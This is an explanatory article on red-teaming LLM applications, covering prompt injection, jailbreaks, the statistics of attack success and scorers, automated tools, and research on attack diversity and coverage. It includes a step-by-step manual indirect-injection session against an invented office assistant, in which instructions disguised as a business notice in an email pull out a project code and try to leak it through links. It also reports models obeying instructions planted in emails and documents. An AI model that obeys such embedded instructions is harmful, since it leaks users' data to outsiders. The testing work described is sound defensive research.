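# Automated and manual adversarial testing of LLM applications, and failures that come from combined controls

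## What is tested when an LLM application is attacked?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An LLM application is a product that connects an LLM to other software, data and users. Examples include a customer-service chatbot and an assistant that reads a person's mail and answers some of it. Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, means trying to make a system fail, as an attacker would. It can be automated, with software generating, sending and scoring the attempts, or manual, with a person writing each attempt after reading the earlier responses.

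*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the ideas behind red teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religious settings, and the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security later adopted the name and the method. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security vulnerabilities and for inputs that fool classifiers. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which is broad enough to cover nearly any test. Feffer and colleagues found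 that six public exercises differed in their goals, their testers and what they disclosed afterwards.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks her company's assistant to check whether the printer supplier has confirmed Thursday and, if so, to tell Maria. A model by itself can only generate plausible text in response, since it has no access to her mail.

The application first builds the context, which is the full text that the model will receive. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any notes from earlier sessions, a description of the available tools and the worker's question. In the next step, retrieval, the application searches her mailbox and documents and adds the matching passages to the context. It then calls the model. The model may output prose for the worker or a tool call, which is a structured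 request for the application to do something, here to send a mail to Maria. For a tool call, the application parses the output, runs the tool under the worker's account, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Other software may filter the model's final reply before the chat window displays it, turning addresses in the text into links and images.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write this loop as

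*S* → *Y* → *A* → *O* → *S*′

where *S* is the state of the application (the user's goal, the conversation, memory and retrieved material, the tools and the outside environment), *Y* is the sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model generates, *A* is the action that the application parses from *Y*, and *O* is what comes back when the action runs. The result updates the state to *S*′ and the loop starts again. The model accounts for the first arrow only. Someone who tests a bare model tests that arrow, while someone who tests the application also tests the software that fills *S* and the software that acts on *Y*.

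The office assistant, an invented product of a common kind, has six parts that its administrator can switch on or off.

| | Element | What happens when it is on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outside mail | Mail from senders outside the company enters the model's context |
| B | Document search | The assistant searches the user's private documents and adds passages to the context |
| C | Link filter | Software strips links to outside sites from replies |
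| D | Image display | The chat window loads and shows images that a reply refers to |
| E | Memory | Notes from one session return to the context in later sessions |
| F | Mail tool | The model can send mail from the user's account |

An element is any part or setting of an application that can change its behaviour, so the wording of the system prompt would also count. A control is an element whose purpose is to prevent harm. Only C is a control among the six elements, although switching off A or F also protects the user and makes the product less useful. A configuration assigns a state to every element. Six switches give 2⁶ = 64 configurations, and a real product has far more because many of its settings take more than two values.

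Testing only the model can miss vulnerabilities in the rest of the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. An attacker could upload a crafted video file and make the server send requests to internal resources. The developers fixed this by updating the library and isolating it from the network. In another case they cite, researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens in transit, which could only be fixed by transmitting the data more safely. Testing the models alone would have found neither problem. Model tests can also overstate the danger, because an attack that works on a bare model may fail in a product that filters its input. Microsoft's team therefore targets whole systems in many of its operations, and chained several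 techniques in one of them.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The model receives everything in its context as one run of text, including the developer's instructions, the worker's question and a stranger's email. Nothing in the input format guarantees that the model will follow the developer's instructions and treat the email only as data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compare this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form field.

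A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its provider's rules, for example by writing material it would normally refuse to write. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in email, documents, web pages or tool results, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to put text where the application will read it. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user.

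Writers disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The NIST taxonomy classifies a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack". Willison criticized an earlier edition in his blog post *Adversarial Machine Learning*, arguing that NIST had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection or its goal. For a tester, the useful difference is who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the provider's rules and can do so on a model with nothing attached, whereas an indirect injection is an outsider's attack on the user and requires an application that reads outside material.

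How much harm follows depends on the rest of the configuration. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. In the office assistant, a stranger's instruction to forward a contract can at worst produce a strange reply when F is off. With F on, the assistant may send the contract outside the organisation. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, describe a hypothetical shop assistant that summarises customers' orders. The shop's own software passes it hidden fields, such as session identifiers, that the web page never shows. A customer who asks for the technical details of an order may then get those fields. The fault lies in the code that fetched too much, since the model only summarised what it received.

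### Why the same input gives different outputs

An attack that fails once may work later with exactly the same text, partly because of how models generate text. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the decoder draws one token at random according to them. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while at zero the decoder takes the token with the top score. Each chosen token joins the context for the next step, so one different draw can lead to a different sentence or tool call. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations.

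An LLM often gives different outputs for the same input even when the temperature is set to zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces this to how computers add decimal numbers. They round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. In fast serving software, that order depends partly on which requests are processed together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, so other users' requests can change the reply a tester gets. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, one after another. With the cache off, the outputs were identical token for token, but reusing stored work from earlier requests was enough to make them diverge.

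Most of the remaining variation comes from outside the model. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the decoder's draws, does not keep a web page unchanged or prevent a tool from timing out. In the office assistant, a new email may arrive between two attempts and change what the search returns. With E on, the first attempt may leave a note that affects the second, in which case the tester has not repeated the test. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the assembled context, the retrieved passages, the state of the memory and recorded tool results where possible. A tester who saves these can at least tell whether a changed outcome came from the model call or from its surroundings.

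### Success rates and scorers

Because the system's responses vary, one failed attack is weak evidence of safety, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of scenarios in which the attack reaches its goal. The choice between those two units can affect the rate more than the choice of attack does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model. The study had collected 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one response per request for the second. An attack that works on 1% of independent tries has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98, of succeeding at least once in 392. Because the two scores measure different things, they don't show which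 method is better.

A scorer, which may be a rule, a model or a person, also has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A rule suits some goals, such as checking the office assistant's logs to see whether an email left the account. Judging whether a reply contains dangerous advice is harder. In the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues, a model can score simple matters such as hate speech well enough, but they have needed experts for specialised fields such as medicine or cybersecurity.

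Scorer errors do not cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the fraction of successful attacks that the scorer recognises, and FPR the fraction of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is then

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and a scorer judges 80 per cent of the attacks on each system correctly. The reported success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the scorer counts 90 per cent of successful attacks and 30 per cent of failed ones as successes on the first system, compared with 76 and 16 per cent on the second. The second system looks clearly safer only because the scorer's error rates differ between the two.

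### Recording a finding

Microsoft's red team describes five parts of each finding: the system tested; the actor the testers imitate; the tactics, techniques and procedures (the stages of the attack, its methods and the steps to reproduce it); the weakness that made the attack possible; and the impact.

In a record of an attack on the office assistant, the system might be the assistant with A on and C off. The actor is a scammer outside the company. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the procedure is to send the worker an email with concealed instructions and wait until she asks for a summary of her inbox. The weakness is that the model does not reliably separate the developer's instructions from the contents of an email, and that no filter removes links from its reply. The impact is a summary containing the scammer's link, which may install malware or steal data if she clicks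 on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues use nearly the same example to explain their scheme, but the scheme has no separate field for the configuration, and an application with switches needs one. With A off, this email would never have reached the model, so a developer who tried to reproduce the finding with that setting would wrongly close it as a false alarm.

Microsoft's testers play both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The usual practice is narrower. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), in most red teaming a threat means somebody trying to game or break the system.

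### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark gives many models the same tasks and scores them in the same way so that people can compare the results. Many safety benchmarks contain a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that does not change with the target's responses. A real attacker can make an adaptive attack, revising it based on those responses or the target's design. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined, whereas red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new harms, which can then be included in the next benchmark. A model's benchmark score also does not establish how risky a product is, because the same model might help with short stories in one product and summarise patients' records in another.

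Penetration testing is a conventional security exercise in which hired experts try to break into a computer system. It overlaps with adversarial testing of LLM applications, and a good penetration tester would expect to find the video-processing flaw above. But an ordinary security hole is usually reproducible and explainable, and a small change to the code often closes it. A prompt that draws a harmful response from a model may do so only some of the time, for reasons nobody can state, and may have no complete fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) mentions an exception in conventional security, Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general.

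Sinha and colleagues want conventional cyber red teaming and AI red teaming to merge, because attackers go for the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. Opponents of a merger argue that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty rules. For applications, the case for merging is more persuasive, because the office assistant's weak point could as easily be the permissions on its mail account as the model's handling of a stranger's mail. The published work is still divided. Of the papers that Sinha and colleagues compare, none of the 69 on cyber red teams reports an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams reports scanning for or exploiting vulnerabilities in the surrounding software.

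## How does automated testing cover prompts and settings, and what does it miss?

Three tools show how automated testing works. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner with a large library of ready-made attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components that testers use to build their own attacks. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes a tool that writes attacks for a particular application, based on a file in which the tester explains the application's purpose.

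### From an attack goal to a scored reply

The tester first chooses attack goals, which are things the application should never do. Promptfoo has a module, called a plugin, for each kind of goal, such as producing hate speech, agreeing to a contract or leaking data from one user's session into another's. Testers can also add goals specific to their organisation. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* gives the example of a shop whose assistant must not offer refunds outside the shop's policy. For the office assistant, a tester could add a rule against mailing private documents outside the company.

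Each goal needs seed prompts, which are the first versions of the attack. Promptfoo generates five per plugin by default. PyRIT loads seeds from datasets, and garak's attack modules include their own.

Transformations then change the form of a seed while keeping its goal. The software may translate the seed, encode it, rewrite it in a formal tone or attribute it to an invented character. In PyRIT, testers can stack these steps, and the transformations Microsoft lists include turning a prompt into a Word document and writing it across an image. Promptfoo writes its tests in English unless the tester names other languages, so a default run doesn't test how the office assistant handles an email in Polish.

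The tester next chooses which application settings to test, such as the model version, system prompt and temperature. Promptfoo can also store descriptions of several application states and generate separate tests for each. Because replies vary, the software sends each prompt more than once, and garak lets the tester set the number of responses per prompt and the random seed. A scorer then judges every reply. Promptfoo uses a second language model to grade the reply, and the tester can adjust this grading with examples of passes and failures, while garak compares a detector's score with a threshold that the tester can set.

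The three tools use different words for the same steps.

| Step | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the attack | probe | seed dataset | plugin |
| Changing its form | buff | converter | strategy |
| Receiving the attack | generator | target | target |
| Judging the reply | detector | scorer | grader |

Finally, testers have to remove duplicates, or repeated examples of one weakness will fill the report. Exact copies are easy to find, but the same trick in new words is much harder to recognise. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines harmful requests with jailbreak tactics and blocks a combination once it has worked. It blocks only that exact combination, so a successful tactic can come back with a different request.

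Some strategies also revise a failed attack and try again, which the next section covers. Promptfoo's *Architecture* explains that such a test ends as soon as one attempt works. Stopping early saves money, but the tester doesn't learn how often that attack would work or whether others would too.

### How large the grid becomes

Suppose a tester has 200 seed prompts and wants to try each in 12 transformations, 5 languages and 3 temperatures, with 10 repeats. The number of calls is

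200 × 12 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 360,000.

Scoring with a language model takes another 360,000 calls, and an agent that uses tools may call its model several times per attempt. Runs of this size are feasible. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports an experiment that made 305,400 attempts against an agent and took 96 hours of GPU computing.

The grid is still a small part of what a tester could try, because it contains only one configuration of the office assistant. Running it on all 64 would take about 23 million calls. A later section explains how testers choose a smaller set of configurations. The prompts alone can also be too numerous to test fully. Zymet and colleagues drew on about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics gives 50,000 × 13,000², or more than 8 trillion, possible instructions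 for the program that writes the attacks. Their experiments ran 10,000 trials each, which left nearly all the combinations untested. Random combinations succeeded in 8.8% to 25.2% of trials, depending on the target model, and a program that favoured combinations resembling earlier successes reached 45% to 56.7%.

### What repeated tries can establish

If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that *n* tries find it at least once is therefore

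1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a single try finds the attack, is 10%, a tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of finding it. The tester needs 299 tries if *p* is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

The same formula limits what a run with no successful attacks can prove. After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A hundred failed attempts therefore show only that *p* is probably below 3%. That may not be low enough, because even an attack that works once in 200 tries has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once if a scammer emails it to a thousand employees.

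In the grid above, each combination of prompt, transformation, language and temperature gets ten tries. If all ten attacks fail, the upper bound on *p* is still about 26%. An attack that works 1% of the time in just one of the 36,000 combinations has less than a 10% chance of being detected, despite the 360,000 calls. If the same attack worked 1% of the time in every combination, the tester would expect 3,600 successes. A grid is therefore good at finding weaknesses that appear under many conditions, but it will probably miss a rare one that needs a particular prompt and setting.

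The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, but they aren't when the office assistant's memory is on. If the application returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt, a hundred tries of that prompt provide no more information than one.

Prompts differ as well, so an average success rate can mislead. If one of 100 prompts always works and the other 99 never do, the average rate is 1%, but repeating one randomly chosen prompt 299 times has only a 1% chance of finding the weakness. Trying every prompt once is certain to find it. When tries are limited, it usually makes sense to try many prompts first and then repeat the promising ones.

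### How temperature changes the answer

Sampling settings can change *p* by several orders of magnitude. Take a simplified case in which the model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies, and only two tokens are possible. If the refusing token scores *d* points higher than the complying one, the probability of compliance at temperature *T* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d*/*T*)).

With *d* = 5, this gives a failure probability of about 0.0045% at a temperature of 0.5, 0.67% at 1 and 3.4% at 1.5. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, a tester would need about 66,000 tries at 0.5, 447 at 1 and 86 at 1.5. At a temperature of zero, the decoder would always choose the refusal. Real replies involve many tokens, so these figures only illustrate how strongly temperature can affect the failure rate.

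*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that leaves harmful requests unchanged and varies only how the decoder chooses tokens. The attack raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models. Those models are now old, so the size of the increase can't be used to predict how current models would respond.

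When a tester tries 50 settings and keeps the worst reply, some of the apparent effect of the settings may come simply from having 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the same objection to comparing 392 responses with one. A fair test gives the default setting the same number of tries.

The temperatures to include in the grid depend on who controls the setting. If a company lets programmers choose the temperature when they use its model, it should test the whole permitted range. In the office assistant, the administrator fixes the temperature and a stranger sending email can't change it. If that assistant runs at 0.5, a failure that appears only at 1.5 is no danger to it, although the failure may help the tester choose which prompts to try more times at 0.5. Finding no failures at 0 is only weak evidence that an assistant running at 1 is safe.

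### When the scorer is wrong

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security company NVISO, describes a test of Promptfoo on a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. The chatbot had tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending mail. Ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool, but no software enforced this, so the model itself had to refuse other requests. Promptfoo scored 93.33% of the tests as passed. When the tester read the replies, he found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. These percentages fit 14 and 13 passes in 15 tests, which would mean that one scoring error had halved the reported attack success rate.

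In another of those tests, the grader correctly marked a reply as a failure because the model claimed to have included a confidential file. A model can make that claim without fetching the file, or fetch a file without mentioning it, so the application's log of tool calls would be better evidence than the reply.

False alarms become the larger problem when real successes are rare. Suppose that 360 of the 360,000 attempts in the grid succeed, and that the scorer flags 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures. It will flag about 324 successes and 3,596 failures. Only 8% of the flagged replies are real successes, and the reported success rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

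Published accuracy figures may not show this. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes measuring the project's detectors by precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes), recall (the share of real successes that the detector flags) and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision depends on how common successes are, so the scorer in the example above would have 99% precision on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, but has only 8% in the grid.

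A single accuracy figure is even less informative. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% detection accuracy for a scorer that combines word rules, a comparison of meaning and signs in the model's behaviour. If fewer than 11% of attempts succeed, a scorer that never flags anything would be more than 89% accurate.

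Combining scorers can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a Talk Python podcast interview, gives the example of a rule that counts a reply as a success only if it is not a refusal and a judge also finds violent content in it. If two scorers each wrongly count 10% of failures as successes and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree lowers that rate to 1%. But if each also misses 10% of successes, the pair misses 19%.

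People can correct the reported rate by reading a random sample of the replies, as long as they sample both the flagged and the unflagged ones. Suppose a scorer flags 600 of 10,000 replies. Reviewers read 200 flagged replies and find that 150 are real successes, or 75%. They also read 200 of the 9,400 unflagged replies and find 4 successes, or 2%. The estimated total is

600 × 0.75 + 9,400 × 0.02 = 450 + 188 = 638.

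The scorer mislabeled more than 300 replies, but its 6% rate is close to the corrected rate of 6.4% because its false alarms and misses happen to be about equal in number. If reviewers had read only the flagged replies, they would have lowered the rate to 4.5%, making the estimate less accurate.

A small sample of unflagged replies gives only a rough estimate of how many successes were missed. Finding four successes in a sample of 200 is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 50 to 470 missed successes in the whole set. Most of the uncertainty comes from this sample, so extra reading time is better spent on unflagged replies.

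Another method is to estimate the scorer's error rates once and rearrange the formula from the previous section:

*α* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This works poorly when successes are rare. In the grid, using a false-alarm rate of 0.9% when the true one is 1% would double the estimate of *α*. Error rates also differ between targets, so a correction measured on one application may be wrong for the next. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) treats such instability in evaluators as a general problem for automated scanners, because the headline success rate depends on the evaluators. garak can calculate a confidence interval for its results, but an interval based only on variation in scores between samples doesn't account for any consistent error by the detector.

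### Many successes can come from few techniques

Even with perfect scoring, thousands of successful attacks may be versions of the same few tricks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this by training agents on attacks. Developers often retrain an agent on successful prompt injections so that it learns to ignore them. If the attacks cover many techniques, the retrained agent should also resist attacks it has never seen.

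The researchers ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. Both programs use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model that writes the attacks whenever one works. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on. The most successful kind could hijack the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

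The experiment is small, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the results are not failure rates for ordinary use. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker agent in two further comparisons and the stronger one in a fourth, but each of those three results differs by only one or two tasks. The retraining method mattered even more than the collection. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy recorded good behaviour instead of rewarding it for its own, attacks succeeded against the version trained on PISmith's collection in only 5 of the 40 tasks. That version also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53.61% compared with 60.82%. The experiment shows that more working attacks need not make better training data, but it provides weaker evidence that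 lack of variety was the reason.

A second analysis by He and colleagues supports that explanation. They had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task was already finished. They converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and used a statistical method to find a small set of recurring strategies. A model then rated how fully those strategies explained an attack from another source, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a program keeps finding new strategies, this score should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages.

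Both programs already had features intended to encourage variety, but these worked on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attack model could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues' own program, also called PIPETTE, gives an extra reward of

success × (1 − score),

where success is 1 or 0 and the score measures how well known strategies explain the new attack. A failed attack gets nothing, however original it is, and a successful copy of a known strategy gets almost nothing. The program rebuilds its list of strategies as it goes, so it can't keep earning the reward with one new idea. Its collection reached a score of about 0.60 on the same unseen attacks. This is encouraging, though the measure depends on a language model's judgement and on attacks from a single source.

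Attackers succeeded against agents hardened with PIPETTE in at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, even with about 250 tries at each. The hardening combined more varied attacks with a new retraining method, so the result can't be attributed to variety alone. Damianakis and Psounis cite another experiment that suggests variety helps. When researchers added attacks based on just two templates to an agent's training, its failure rate on an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

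### Measuring technique coverage

To measure coverage, testers need a list of what to cover, and the choice of list affects what they measure. Wei and colleagues used six categories of harm and required at least one detected failure in each. Six successful prompts could meet that requirement even if they all used the same technique.

Damianakis and Psounis instead count ways of constructing a prompt injection. Their list, PIATLAS, has six classes, including disguising the source of the text, making the text hard for filters to read and giving the model social reasons to comply. The classes contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Technique coverage is the share of these that produced at least one successful injection against a given target. The same procedure labels every program's attacks from their text alone, so a program gets no credit for trying to use a technique if the text doesn't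 show it.

Their own program, AutoPI, goes through the whole list. For each task, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique, then reworks the failures using comments from a judge. AutoPI stops at the first success. The researchers compared it with other programs on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. PIMiner prepares a library of strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill trains its attack model against increasingly resistant targets.

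| Program | Tasks broken at equal cost | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full list | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, reworking one known attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many tasks as the full version of AutoPI but reached ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. The two AutoPI rows show the same tradeoff within one program. Staying close to an attack that already works breaks more tasks but finds fewer kinds of successful attack than going through the list.

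AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to measure coverage. They checked for this in two ways. First, they compared 98 successful attacks from each program. AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, so AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to between two and three. Second, they measured how varied the attacks were without using the list. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied on tasks that a standard attack had failed to break, but across all tasks PIMiner matched AutoPI on one version of the measure and did better on the other. AutoPI probably does find a wider range of attacks than PIMiner, but by a smaller margin than 31 to 22.

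Low technique coverage can mean that the target is strong or that the test is weak. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 tasks and covered 9 of the 34 techniques, although it had worked through the same list. Testers should also report which techniques they tried. A technique that failed for them may still work for someone else. Three techniques that never succeeded for AutoPI, including emotional appeal and breaking the text into fragments, succeeded for other programs.

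An omitted technique always makes the target look at least as safe as it is. Let *R*ₐ be the share of tasks on which the target withstands the best attack using technique *a*. Someone who tests only a subset *S* of all techniques *C* finds the weakest point in *S*, and

min over *S* of *R*ₐ ≥ min over *C* of *R*ₐ.

The difference can be large even when the attacker can choose any technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general attack program in 60% of tasks, but only 36% when the program had to disguise every injection as a new turn in the conversation. The general program could have used the same disguise but evidently didn't use it enough.

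### What the grid leaves out

Automated tools can also miss parts of the application. The Talk Python interview recommends testing through the same screens that customers use, because a tester who sends prompts straight to a model may reach the wrong version or, with the office assistant, bypass the link filter and image display. To test an indirect injection, the tester also has to put the attack in an email and then ask the assistant an innocent question. PyRIT supports this by letting one attack have several targets, such as a storage account that receives the text and an application that later reads it, but the tester has to set up the sequence.

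Failures that develop over time are even harder to detect. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found limitations in how PyRIT tracks an agent's state and analyses behaviour over long periods. If the office assistant stores a false instruction today and acts on it next week, a scorer that reads each reply separately may flag neither.

As with benchmarks, the most basic gap is harms that nobody has listed. These harms have no seed prompts or scorer, so software can provoke such a failure and still record a pass. For example, garak normally applies only the detectors suggested for the attack it is running. If a prompt written to elicit hate speech made the office assistant reveal a colleague's home address, the hate speech detector is not designed to flag it.

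## What does an attacker learn by reading the responses?

A test that records only success or failure discards most of the information in a response. A person who reads a failed response can often tell what stopped the attack and change the next attempt accordingly. In an adaptive attack, the attacker does this repeatedly, using each response to infer something about the target and revise the next attempt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models with adaptive attacks.

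An attacker can use an attempt that nearly works to solve a problem in parts. Suppose an attack has to get three things right, such as its apparent source, its wording and its position in an email, with ten options for each and only one that works. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked may need 10³ = 1,000 attempts. If the responses show which parts were right, 30 attempts are enough. Real applications give vaguer clues, so the reduction is usually smaller.

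*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by building on earlier results. At OpenAI, a language model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions, either in independent attempts or in a sequence where it could use what it had learned. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on more of the test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries. But the gain may not come from reading replies alone, because the attacker's query tool can also return judge models' comments and the probabilities of the target's tokens.

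### Clues in a response

A tester can look in the responses for signs of which control acted, which tools exist, how the application handles errors and what it treats as trustworthy. Most of these signs have more than one explanation.

| Response | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same short refusal to very different requests | A filter stopped the request before the model ran | The model learned a stock refusal in training |
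| A summary that omits one email | A filter removed the email | The search didn't find it |
| A gap where a link should be | A filter edited the reply | The model left the link out |
| An error that names a missing field | The model tried to call a real tool | The model made up the error |
| A request for confirmation | The application classes the action as risky | The model asked without any rule requiring it |

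These explanations are harder to tell apart when an application has several controls. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan outside content before it reaches the model, checks within the model, fixed rules on which web addresses the agent may open, and a confirmation step for high-impact actions. Any of them could stop the same attack, so a developer who sees only "attack failed" can't tell whether all four worked or three failed and the last one caught it.

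If a tool call fails and the agent tries a different tool, the attacker learns that both tools exist and that the agent will look for a way around a block. A detailed error message may also list the fields a tool expects, so the attacker doesn't have to guess them.

The most useful thing an attacker learns is often what the application trusts, and automated attackers can learn this too. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacking agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked against GPT-5.1 without human guidance. It settled on a small set of attacks that imitated sources agents tend to obey, such as technical documentation, compliance policies and internal memos. GPT-Red, the attacking agent that Wallace and colleagues trained, found a different weakness. It wrote a search result in the style of the target's reasoning, and the target treated the planted reasoning as its own.

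### A manual session on the office assistant

Suppose a tester has an employee's test account, an outside email address and a planted document containing an invented project code. She wants to get the code out of the company. She doesn't know that the assistant has outside mail, document search and the link filter turned on, and image display, memory and the mail tool turned off.

She starts by emailing a harmless instruction from the outside address, asking the assistant to end its summary with a particular word. She then switches to the employee's account and asks for a summary of the inbox. The summary mentions the request but doesn't end with the word, so the email reached the model and no filter removed the instruction. She guesses that the model ignores instructions that an outsider openly addresses to it.

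To test that guess, she puts the same request in a routine business notice, and this time the word appears. The model's resistance seems to depend on how an instruction looks, so she can try something more serious.

She keeps the form of the notice but uses it to tell the assistant to mail the project code to the outside address. The assistant displays the code and explains that it can't send mail. Document search clearly works, and the model followed as much of the instruction as it could. A scorer that checked only for outgoing mail would have recorded an ordinary failure. Models can be wrong about their own tools, so she asks the assistant, from the employee's account, to send a harmless note to a colleague. It can't send that either.

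The code is now on the employee's screen, but an outsider still can't receive it. Her next email asks for a link to an outside site with the code in its address, so that clicking it would send the code to that site. The reply has a gap where the link should be. Either the model left the link out or software removed it. She deletes the attack emails and, as the employee, asks for the address of a well-known public website. The same gap appears, so a filter is probably removing all outside links, and the model probably followed the instruction in her email.

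No data left the company, and a tool that scored only leaks would report no successful attack. But the tester has learned that the model follows instructions in strangers' emails, and that only the link filter and the missing mail tool prevented a leak. If the administrator later switches on the mail tool, the tester's third email may work unchanged.

She should repeat the important steps before relying on them. If the first two emails each had a 50% chance of working, she would still see a failure followed by a success a quarter of the time, and her theory about the business notice would be wrong.

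### When the attacker can't see the reply

The tester could read the employee's screen, but a scammer who sends the same email usually can't. Automated attackers may also see more than an outsider would. Wallace and colleagues typically show GPT-Red the user's latest message and the original text that it will alter. GPT-Red can query the target a limited number of times and sometimes sees a full record of what the target did. Success under these conditions shows what an attacker could do after practicing on the target.

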